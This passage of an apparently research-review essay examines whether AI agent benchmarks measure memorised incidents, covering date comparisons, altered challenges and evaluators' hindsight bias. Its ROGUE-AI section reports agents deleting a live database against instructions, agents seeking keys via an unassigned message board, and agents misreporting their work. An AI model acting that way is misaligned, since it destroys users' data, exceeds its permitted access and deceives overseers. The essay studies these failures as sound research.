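Among cases chosen in the same way, the older ones no longer look harder. They now look easier by 3 points, as recall would predict, but the interval runs from about −15 to +21 points, so this result is as inconclusive as the kernel result.

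The comparison by date is also unclear because He and colleagues don't state a cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAILOR's main model. If the cutoff is May 2025, as Jang and colleagues list it, the 2025 group contains flaws from before and after it, and only the 2026 group is clearly later. TAILOR also collects the public advisories, patches and demonstrations for each CVE before it starts. An agent that already has this information gains less from remembering it, which would shrink any gap in results between the groups.

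### Too few later cases, or no earlier ones

Jang and colleagues decided not to compare results on CVEs published before and after the models' cutoffs because too few were recent enough. Their benchmark has 45 tasks, based on 40 CVEs in Linux and Windows, that ask agents to use known kernel flaws to gain a specific kind of control over the machine. Only three of the CVEs were published after any model's cutoff. For five of the seven models with a documented cutoff, there was just one.

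Each setting contains 16 later attempts because several models faced the same three CVEs, some models in more than one agent program. The paper could have reported a larger number by treating these attempts as 16 separate cases, but that would have counted the same flaws repeatedly.

The 16 are also unrepresentative. Thirteen are Windows tasks. Without a demonstration of the flaw to start from, the best agent solved 1 of 20 tasks on Windows, compared with 14 of 25 on Linux. Nine of the 16 come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which have the earliest cutoffs and are among the weakest models in the study. Neither solved any task without a demonstration, whatever the task's date. A pooled success rate would almost certainly have dropped sharply after the cutoff even if no model remembered anything. Jang and colleagues therefore report only how many later CVEs each model had, which is more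 useful than a success rate that readers would have misread.

Ullah and colleagues had the opposite problem, because all of their cases came after the May 2024 cutoff of their models, o3 and o4-mini. They ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, and it reproduced 428 of them (51%) in up to three runs. They write that the choice of dates ensures "zero prior exposure during model training".

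The cutoff doesn't rule out recall entirely, because discussion of some of these flaws, or even a patch, could have been public before both the CVE entry and the cutoff. Most of the affected code is older still. But the models can't have learned much from write-ups published after the cutoff, and half of 841 is a lot of successes. The result is good evidence that agents can reproduce flaws without recalling their CVE entries.

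The CVE-GENIE evaluation can't show how much recall adds, because it has no group of earlier cases for comparison. The agents also received each flaw's description, patch, security advisories and any published demonstration. When Ullah and colleagues repeated 15 of the easier cases with only the description, CVE-GENIE still reproduced 9.

### Other things that change with the date

Even with thousands of cases, a comparison by date would not isolate recall, because the flaws on each side of the cutoff differ in other ways. Newer flaws are often in newer code, which may have defences that older versions lacked. Researchers may also find the easy flaws in a well-examined program first. In both cases the newer flaws would be harder, so the model would seem to have relied on recall even if it hadn't. If evaluators instead choose notoriously difficult old cases for their benchmark, the difficulty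 of those cases can hide the effect of recall.

Uncertain cutoffs usually make the gap look too small. Jang and colleagues found no documented cutoff for one of their models, Kimi K2.5, and only a month for several others. If a model learned some cases from the "later" group during training, the two groups become more alike. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation even in projects created after the reported cutoff. The gap also looks too small when incidents are documented late. Pu and colleagues dated each kernel flaw by its patch, but KernelCTF publishes write-ups only after a grace period. A flaw patched in August 2024 counts as earlier than the September cutoff even if its write-up appeared months later. Some of the 58 older flaws may therefore have been nearly as unfamiliar to the model as the 42 newer ones.

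General knowledge is harder to deal with. A model's knowledge of software becomes more outdated as programs change after the training cutoff. This alone can make it do worse on later incidents, even if it has memorised none of the earlier ones.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work this problem out for forecasts of past events. They divide a model's score into skill, recency and leakage. Recency is legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff, and leakage is memory of the outcome. They define the inflation of a score in terms of the model's errors on questions whose answers were known before the cutoff:

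*inflation = average error the model would make using legitimate knowledge only − average error it actually makes*

Evaluators can observe a model's actual error but not its legitimate error, which is the error it would make without memorised answers. For incidents after the training cutoff the two are the same, because the model can't have memorised anything. For earlier incidents, the legitimate error could be as low as the observed error, in which case inflation is zero, or as high as the worst possible score. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in between fits the data equally well unless evaluators assume something about how recency affects error, so adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

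Equal scores on old and new flaws therefore don't prove that a test is free of recall. Suppose a benchmark's older flaws are harder, so that a model with no memory of them would reproduce 45% of the old ones and 60% of the new. If memory raises the first figure to 60%, the two scores match, and the comparison doesn't reveal that the score on older flaws is inflated by 15 percentage points.

Zhang and Stadie also demonstrate the opposite error. They scored five leading models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and split these questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but an auditor would normally read this difference as contamination.

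### Separating recall from general knowledge

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to separate recall from recency. One is to look for a sudden change in performance at the training cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes ends where the training data ends. The other is to compare the model with a second one that has a different cutoff and can't have memorised the cases in question. If both get worse on the later cases by the same amount, those cases are probably harder or less familiar to both. If only the first model gets worse, the difference is an estimate of how much recall inflated its score.

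They tried this on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model's relative success rate changed significantly at any other date tested. These models are old, but the result shows that a comparison by date can detect recall when there are enough cases and a suitable model to compare with. It also suggests that a fall of about 9 points is a plausible size for the effect. That is well inside the kernel study's interval, so the study could easily have missed an effect of this size.

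On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but no significant inflation in five other models whose simple before-and-after gaps had suggested it. They report the smallest effect each of these tests could reliably have detected, and they don't treat the null results as proof that there was no inflation. Pu and colleagues would have had to add a similar warning about effects below 28 points.

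The choice of second model strongly affects the result. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is too weak to benefit much from recent knowledge, one null result became an apparent inflation of 0.055.

CyberGym has some of the data needed for a comparison like this. It includes 142 flaws from after GPT-4.1's cutoff and 88 from after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so 54 fall between the two cutoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have learned about those 54. If GPT-4.1 did poorly on later flaws because it couldn't recall them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have kept its usual success rate on the 54. The before-and-after totals don't list these flaws separately. Even if they did, the answer would probably be unclear, because at success rates of around 10% each model would succeed on only about five of them.

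### Do models do better on famous cases?

Evaluators can also compare incidents by publicity. If recall matters, a model should do better on a case that thousands of documents describe than on an equally hard one that has only a catalogue entry. Both cases can come from the same month, so evaluators don't need to know the model's training cutoff precisely.

Zhang and Stadie's work gives a reason to expect such an effect. They trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. They also varied how many documents covered each question. The Brier score improved more when more documents stated the outcome, by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four.

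The simulated Equifax breach and Dumbbell A, a famous network and an invented one that shared a flaw, allow only a very small comparison by publicity. Larger comparisons need a measure of publicity, such as whether a flaw has a public proof of concept, a working demonstration that anybody can download. He and colleagues had entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 174 CVEs. TAILOR reproduced 49 of the 76 with a linked proof of concept (64%) and 52 of the 98 without one (53%). Ullah and colleagues report similar figures for the 25 most common types of flaw in their set, which add up to 178 of 319 with a proof of concept (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%).

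Memory can hardly explain this advantage for well-documented cases, because all of the CVEs in the second comparison were published after the models' cutoffs. CVE-GENIE's agents did better because they received the proof of concept and could read it, as could TAILOR's agents. Recall would produce a similar gap between documented and undocumented cases, so such a gap is evidence of recall only if the evaluators kept the documents away from the agent.

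The CVE-GENIE figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Ullah and colleagues state that 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs had no proof of concept, and that about 49% of all 841 had none. Those totals imply success rates of about 46% with a proof of concept and 56% without, the reverse of what their breakdown by type shows. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

Severity is another rough measure of publicity, since critical flaws usually attract more attention than moderate ones. TAILOR's success rate was between 55% and 63% for critical, high-severity and medium-severity flaws alike. If the extra attention helped the model, the effect was either too small to show in these rates or offset by something else.

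Jang and colleagues come closer to measuring what models remember, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. They ran every task once without a proof of concept and once with one. With it, successes across all agents and models roughly tripled, from 37 of 495 to 113 of 495. Even Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, went from 14 to 23 of the 25 Linux tasks. Nearly all of the flaws predate the models' training cutoffs, and many have public exploits. If the models had remembered this material well enough to use it, supplying a proof of concept should have changed little. This suggests that having an exploit in the training data is far from enough for an agent to use it when needed, at least when the exploit is this intricate. The result doesn't rule out partial recall, such as remembering which function was at fault.

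A program's popularity is also hard to separate from how easy the task is. TAILOR failed 88 times, 52 of them while trying to get the vulnerable program running. A widely used program tends to have clear instructions and ready-made packages, so an agent can set it up more easily whether or not it remembers anything about the flaw. Ullah and colleagues found that CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of flaws in software libraries, many of which take a single command to install, but only 18% of those in desktop applications. A model also knows more about a popular program's code overall, and because that knowledge would help with a new flaw in the same program, it counts as ability rather than recall of the case.

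Bug-repair benchmarks supply much of the other evidence on recall, but they are little help in comparing famous and obscure cases because they contain few obscure projects. SWE-bench Verified has only popular public Python projects, and *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, does not extend its results beyond projects like these.

Zhang and Stadie's analysis suggests that averages may be the wrong thing to look at, because leakage is concentrated in certain questions. In their analysis, inflation on a question depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without memory and on how much of the outcome the model absorbed in training. Inflation is therefore largest for surprising outcomes that training covered well, and it almost vanishes for easy questions and obscure ones. In their experiment with planted documents, inflation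 was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

Something similar probably holds for incidents, although the formula applies only to forecasts. CyberGym consists largely of flaws that an automated tool found and that developers typically fixed by changing about seven lines. Few people wrote about these flaws at length, so models had little to recall, and a flat result across 1,507 of them is unsurprising. Recall is likely to help far more when evaluators rebuild an incident as heavily documented as the Equifax breach than it does on average in CyberGym.

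## Changing the details of a known case

Evaluators can change the details of a famous case so that an agent relying on its memory of the original would behave differently from one relying on what it finds in the environment. This method, called counterfactual perturbation, needs only one case, whereas comparing incidents by date takes dozens and so can't show how a model succeeded on a particular breach.

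Evaluators change the details of a known case to lower the chance that a model succeeds from memory alone. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, if the changes cut that chance from 80% to 10%, a success would multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 9 instead of 1.1, and a failure would divide them by 9.

Changing the details only works if the altered case is no harder than the original. Suppose the change also cuts an able model's success rate from 90% to 45%. A success still multiplies the odds that the model is able by 4.5, but a failure divides them by only about 1.6, because an able model would now often fail too. Much of the argument over published results is about whether scores fell because models could no longer rely on recall or because the altered cases were harder.

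### Surface, structure and cause

A surface change replaces names, wording or layout but leaves the solution the same. A structural change alters how the parts connect, for instance by moving a flaw into different surrounding code. The old solution no longer works unmodified, though its main idea may still help. A change of cause removes or replaces the fault that made the case famous, so the remembered answer is wrong.

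| What changes | What a success suggests | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The agent didn't need the original wording, but it may have remembered the solution | It relied on familiar names or phrases, or the new version is harder to read |
| Structure | It adapted the old solution or worked out a new one | It relied on the original arrangement, or the new arrangement is harder |
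| Cause | It worked from the evidence in front of it | If it gave the old answer, it probably relied on memory. If it gave another wrong answer or none, the case may have been too hard |

Changing the cause of the incident is the most informative change because it can produce a mistake that suggests recall. An agent that blames the fault from the published post-mortem, when that fault is no longer there, has probably recited it, whereas a confused agent could give any wrong answer. This isn't certain, because some faults are so common that an experienced investigator who had never heard of the case would suspect them first.

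### From altered arithmetic to altered incidents

The method was first used on questions with a single answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a basic assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. For example, the models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, or judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

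Wu and colleagues took two precautions that later tests have not always copied. They checked that a model understood the changed rule by asking it a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. They also chose number bases that kept the additions about equally hard, so that a lower score would point to dependence on the familiar version rather than to harder sums.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Across the 25 models they tested, changing the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Adding conditions to a problem, a structural change, lowered scores further. The largest drops, up to 65%, came from adding an irrelevant fact.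 In one problem about how many kiwis a boy had picked, models subtracted the five that were described as smaller than average. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

That conclusion was too strong for the main experiment. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models scored significantly differently on the new versions than on the original problems. For five of those eight, the difference was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

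They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for a language model whether or not it has seen the problem before. When they accounted for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. An evaluator who means to change only the familiar details of a problem can therefore make it harder by accident, even in school arithmetic, where difficulty is much easier to control than in a simulated network.

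More recent models cope better with altered problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and a version of Qwen3, lost 53% and 47%. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well but had more trouble when the text was hard to read. When the letters ran up and down the page, Gemini's score fell to 65% and Qwen3's to about 1%. A model can't solve a problem it can't read, so these losses are poor evidence that the models had memorised the originals.

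In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. The stronger of the four models tested, such as o4-mini, handled rewording, typing errors and new formatting well. But when a version rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway. They were much better at detecting that essential information was missing. These are older models, and calculating an answer isn't the same as reciting a remembered one. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on surface tests and miss a change that makes the usual answer wrong, so surface tests can't replace tests that change an incident's cause.

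### Evolve-CTF: one puzzle in 24 versions

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, brought the method to agents. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a capture-the-flag challenge written in the programming language Python and generates a family of versions that look different but behave the same. It changes the code in three ways:

1. It can replace the names of variables, functions and classes, either with programming terms or with random strings in several languages.
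2. It can insert material that has no effect, such as loops that never run, conditional branches, unused functions or comments. It can also insert all four together.
3. It can run the result through PyObfuscator, an outside program that disguises code by renaming everything, encrypting the text inside it and compressing the whole file.

The tool can add none of the four insertions, any one of them, or all four, which gives six choices. Each choice can come with or without new names and with or without obfuscation, so there are 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. The tool runs the reference solution on every version to confirm that it still works.

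Honarvar and colleagues built families from 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from another public collection, Intercode. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and ran four a second time with reasoning set to high, giving 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times, for almost 25,000 runs in all. In each run, the agent could submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens.

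| Version of the challenge | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% |
| Conditional branches inserted | 95.1% |
| Unused functions inserted | 94.3% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator only | 28.4% |
| Obfuscator after other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming or using one kind of insertion hurt agents' performance only slightly. Combining all four kinds hurt it much more, even though the tool limits how much it inserts, which keeps the combined version about as long as a version with one kind. Agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges, 4,535 after renaming, and 8,776 on the versions with all four kinds, where they often searched the code for key terms instead of reading it through. Setting reasoning to high made little difference.

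The obfuscator's effect is larger than the averages suggest. Three of the 16 challenges only require the agent to run the program it is given, and agents solved nearly every version of them. Those three account for about 19 percentage points of every average in the table, so agents must have solved only about 5% to 12% of the obfuscated versions of the other 13.

### What the Evolve-CTF results show about memory

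Honarvar and colleagues present challenge families as a way to tell whether an agent understands a challenge or relies on familiar names and memorised code. Almost no agents failed after the renaming, which partly answers the question, because an agent that could reproduce a solution only when it saw the original text would have failed.

The 24 versions don't rule out recall of the solution, because it is the same in all of them. In one Cybench challenge, the agent has to undo a simple cipher, and an agent that remembers how can do so whatever the variables are called. Evolve-CTF changes only the code, so an agent could also recognise the challenge from its unchanged task description.

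The obfuscated versions are better evidence about one kind of recall, memory of the flag itself. These programs behave as before, so their flags are presumably unchanged, and an agent that had memorised a flag could have submitted it without reading the code. Agents rarely solved these versions, so they can't have remembered many flags.

The falling scores don't measure how much agents had relied on memory. The agent ran out of tokens in 97.9% of failed runs and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes made the models work harder but didn't usually lead them into faulty reasoning. A skilled person would also need longer to read obfuscated code. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that an obfuscated program was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it, but the script contained a syntax error. The model tried several other approaches before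 it got the script right, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish.

The choice of challenges limits the study further. Honarvar and colleagues kept only those that several earlier models could already solve reliably, because making an unsolvable puzzle harder would show nothing. This is sensible for measuring robustness, but it would also have kept any challenges the earlier models had solved from memory. The study also has no challenges too new for the models to have seen, so its results can't separate the effect of making recall less useful from the effect of added difficulty.

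### A control for difficulty

Chen and colleagues, whose grading of recall on SWE-bench Verified appeared earlier, added the missing comparison for bug repair. They made four changes to each task:

1. They reworded the bug report.
2. They gave the project's own files, classes and functions new names, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The agent saw only the new names, and software translated its commands back before running them.
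3. They changed the order of the functions and classes within each file.
4. They rewrote the code around the fault in a different form that did the same thing.

For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. Together, the four changes lowered success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the four changes applied separately, the new names caused the largest drop.

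They then made the same changes to a set of bugs from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. These tasks were newer than the models, which therefore couldn't have learned the fixes. This time the success rates held up. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

*effect of familiarity = drop on cases the model may know − drop on cases it cannot know*

Scores fell only on the older bugs, which is good evidence that agents had benefited from something familiar in them. If the changes had simply made bugs harder to fix, scores should have fallen on the newer bugs too. The changes did add some work, since agents took more steps on both sets.

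It is less clear whether the agents were familiar with the fixes or with the projects. New names may make a remembered fix harder to recall, but they also make a model's general knowledge of these popular projects less useful, and that knowledge counts as ability. More than 80% of the extra actions that agents took on the altered tasks went on exploring the project, as one would expect if they no longer knew their way around it. The newer tasks may come from less famous projects, where renaming lowers a model's score less. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore reflects the loss of both recall of the cases and general knowledge of the projects, and it leaves out any memory of a fix that survives the renaming.

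General knowledge of the projects may also explain why renaming mattered here but not in Evolve-CTF. An agent can read all of a short puzzle program, but in a large project it uses names to decide where to look.

### Moving a flaw into different code

Shen and colleagues changed more than surface details. They had measured copied patches on 300 flaws from an existing benchmark, SEC-bench. For their own benchmark, PatchBench, they moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and altered the code where the repair belongs, so a word-for-word copy of the historical patch no longer fits. PatchBench has 213 such tasks from 32 projects.

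Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, and the best three stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers added related inputs that should trigger the same flaw, the three agents' success rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When the researchers also checked that the program still did its normal job, the rates fell to roughly half.

The fall from 97% to about half comes from stricter grading, not from losing a remembered patch, because the code is the same at every stage. SEC-bench is a better comparison because it leaves the flaws in their original setting. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash in 97.3% of its tasks, close to the 97% reached on the altered code. Moving and altering the code evidently didn't prevent the best agents from stopping crashes, so they didn't need to copy the old patch exactly.

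This comparison has two weaknesses. The two benchmarks contain different flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. And with scores this close to 100%, a small effect of memory would be hard to see. Moving a flaw also doesn't rule out recall of the idea behind the repair, since an agent that remembers which check was missing can write it again in the new code. Comparing strictly graded repairs of the same flaws before and after the move would show more about recall than any of these figures.

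### ROGUE-AI: removing the blamed cause

The most thorough work on changing the cause of real incidents concerns mistakes made by AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds such incidents from news stories and company reports to examine whether the reported causes are correct.

One of their examples is an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. Reports blamed the fact that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. ROGUE-AI's version is an offline copy of such a project. The agent has to fix a small bug, and if it runs the project's tests to check its work, the tests wipe the live records. In the matched control everything is the same except that the tests use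 a temporary database. Wang and colleagues define the effect of a hazard as:

*effect = rate of harm with the hazard present − rate of harm with only the hazard removed*

They collected 253 reported incidents, checked them against the most detailed source they could find, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. AI agents from several companies did most of the building, and a model from a different company reviewed each build. Ordinary code checked files, records and messages afterwards to determine whether harm had occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done.

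Five models each ran three times in every condition. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The difference was statistically significant for 32 replications. Models caused some harm in another 23, but too little to be sure of a difference, and no harm in the remaining 51.

Wang and colleagues report that 89% of replications reproduced, but that figure includes later attempts. The five models reproduced 57 of the 108 in the main runs, or 53%. Older or weaker models then reproduced another 23 unchanged, and 16 more reproduced after changes such as allowing extra turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The 53% is the better measure of what the five models do, while the 89% better indicates how many of the reports describe a mistake that some model can make.

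### What the controls establish

A low rate of harm in the controls is partly by design. Before testing any model, Wang and colleagues ran a deliberately reckless script in each control and required that it do no damage. In the Replit control, the live records survive however carelessly an agent runs the tests. The control shows that the task alone doesn't produce the harm, which a fair test of the report requires, but not that agents behave more carefully when the hazard is absent. The rate with the hazard present then shows how often agents trigger it during ordinary work.

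Their replication of the incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems comes closer to testing behaviour. In July 2026, agents with an impossible task began coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In the replication, 70 agents worked separately, and half of them lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Because the agents could still have posted in this control, the difference shows that mentioning the board changed what they did.

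Even a clear difference is direct evidence only about the replication, and indirect evidence about the original event. Wang and colleagues don't have the companies' logs, and reports rarely name the model or give its instructions, so the builders filled the gaps with neutral defaults. In 7 replications, every control differed from the incident version in something besides the hazard. The Replit result also depends on the model. The five models together wiped the live records in about half of their runs, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 66 runs.

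The outcome can also depend on who rebuilds the incident. Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was about the same, 11 of 30 runs compared with 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed on whether an incident would repeat in only 6 of the 11 cases. If two faithful reconstructions of one incident give different results almost half the time, a score on a single simulated breach, in ROGUE-AI or elsewhere, partly reflects choices its builders made where the record lacked details.

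Wang and colleagues also controlled well for the side effects of their changes. To find out why agents caused harm, they changed one thing at a time, for example by adding, after each tool output, a note stating the danger and its consequence. Any added text might change what an agent does, so they also tried a neutral note of the same length. With the neutral note, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98% on the replications where models had failed most. With the informative note, it fell to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other four models, so the reduction came from the note's meaning. *GSM-Symbolic* would have benefited from a similar control for its larger numbers.

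### Did the models know the incidents?

ROGUE-AI includes a brief check for recall. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models named the correct incident for 12 of the 108 replications. Seven of those 12 had shown at least some evidence of the reported harm in the main runs, compared with 48 of the other 96.

Recall could have the opposite effect here from the one it has in a simulated attack. An agent that remembers how Replit's agent deleted a database might take more care, and so look safer than it is. The results show no sign of this, since the recognised incidents repeated slightly more often than the rest (58% against 50%). But with only 12 cases, the true rate for recognised incidents could be anywhere from about 21 points lower to 38 points higher than for the rest, by the same approximation as for the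 kernel flaws.

Most of the incidents that qualified for replication date from 2026, so many were probably too recent for the models to have learned about. That would explain why the models recognised so few, and it makes the main results less vulnerable to recall than those of a test built on a 2017 breach. However, a model may still have learned the lesson of an incident it fails to name.

The controls don't fill this gap. They remove the hazard, which tests whether the report was right about the cause. A test of memory would need a case where the remembered answer is wrong and the agent has a chance to give it, but ROGUE-AI never has its agents identify a cause.

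### No altered breaches or outages

Nobody appears to have published a test that takes a named breach, outage or post-mortem, changes the cause and asks an agent to attack or investigate the result. Such a test would be harder to build than an altered arithmetic problem. An intrusion leaves traces in many logs and files. Anyone who changed its cause would have to change all of those traces to match, or the agent might notice the contradiction.

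The available tests of outage investigation hide the cause without changing it. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects about 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. It removes the sentences that give away the cause or the repair, and uses GPT-4.1 to summarise the rest. Other models then have to predict the cause and the repair from the title and summary. This stops a model from reading the answer in the question. But the original reports are still public and the true causes are unchanged, so a model that remembers an outage can answer from memory and get full marks.

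For a breach, the closest published comparison is an unplanned one between the Equifax simulation and Dumbbell A. Both contain the famous Struts flaw, so comparing them gives no evidence of what an agent would do if that flaw were missing.

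## Hindsight in those who build, grade and take the test

Anyone who rebuilds an incident, with or without altered details, already knows how it ended. So do the experts who write the grading checklist and most of the people who read the score. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable than it was after learning it. A score means little without some idea of how hard the task was, and nearly everyone judges the difficulty of a famous incident after reading the solution.

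Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency found the same problem in reviews of intelligence failures. Investigators who ask whether analysts should have seen a surprise attack coming already know that it happened. Heuer brought together psychologists' experiments on such judgements in a 1978 article, which the CIA (1999) republished as a book chapter.

### Judging a war after learning who won

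In the best-known of these experiments, Baruch Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account didn't say who won, and its details pointed both ways. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, for example, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids. As Fischhoff explains in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, one group of 20 students read only this account. The other four groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, but each group was given a different one, so three of the four learned something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the account.

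| Outcome | Estimate from students who learned no outcome | Estimate from students who learned that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six experiments like this, on the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who were told nothing did. Heuer summarises the results, from 547 subjects, as an approximate doubling of the perceived probability. That overstates the effect, because the odds doubled, not the probability. An outcome that students would otherwise have put at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, rose to about 40%, or 2 to 3, rather than 50%. The average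 rise was 10.8 percentage points. The British victory, which writers on the subject often quote, had the largest rise of the 24.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In one class, students rated the importance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won, 4.3 among those who had learned no outcome and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

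The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described this effect in a 1962 book about the attack on Pearl Harbor. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, in a passage that both Fischhoff and Heuer quote. Before the event, the same signal is obscure and could mean several things. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that her book had strongly influenced the experiments. The book showed how people came to blame the naval commander for missing warnings buried in noise.

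### Misremembering one's own forecasts

In a second experiment, before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had 119 people estimate the probability of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. People also tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, but this error was smaller. Both errors were weaker when people were asked after only two weeks.

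The third experiment tested what people think they would have known. About 320 people answered 75 questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and stated their confidence in each answer. Some then saw 25 new questions with the correct answers marked and had to respond as they would have without the marks. Heuer reports that they overrated their knowledge on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another.

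Heuer matched each experiment to a role in intelligence work. Analysts misremember their forecasts, readers of a report think they knew most of it already, and investigators think the analysts should have known. People who forecast the results of agent evaluations, read about them or design the evaluations are in similar positions.

### How large the bias is

Heuer concedes that the subjects were mostly students. He tried to repeat the memory experiment with intelligence analysts, but found only a few who had made numerical forecasts with outcomes that later became clear. The results were not clear-cut, although Heuer thought they tended to support the earlier findings. He also expected the bias to be greater in professionals, whose careers depend on seeming right. Roese and Vohs (2012) review the field in *Hindsight Bias* and describe the evidence on expertise as mixed.

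Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies of hindsight bias and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the information. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

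These results are closer than they look, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. At 0.39 standard deviations, the average person who knows the outcome rates it higher than about 65% of people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions than for real events and case histories, so the effect for incidents is probably somewhat below the average.

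Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. A team led by Chen found an effect of 0.60 among 890 people in 2021. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a related experiment in which the same team found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparisons, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled them. The third replication, by Pinto, also failed. Its abstract shares much of its wording with Seda's, so the two may describe the same project.

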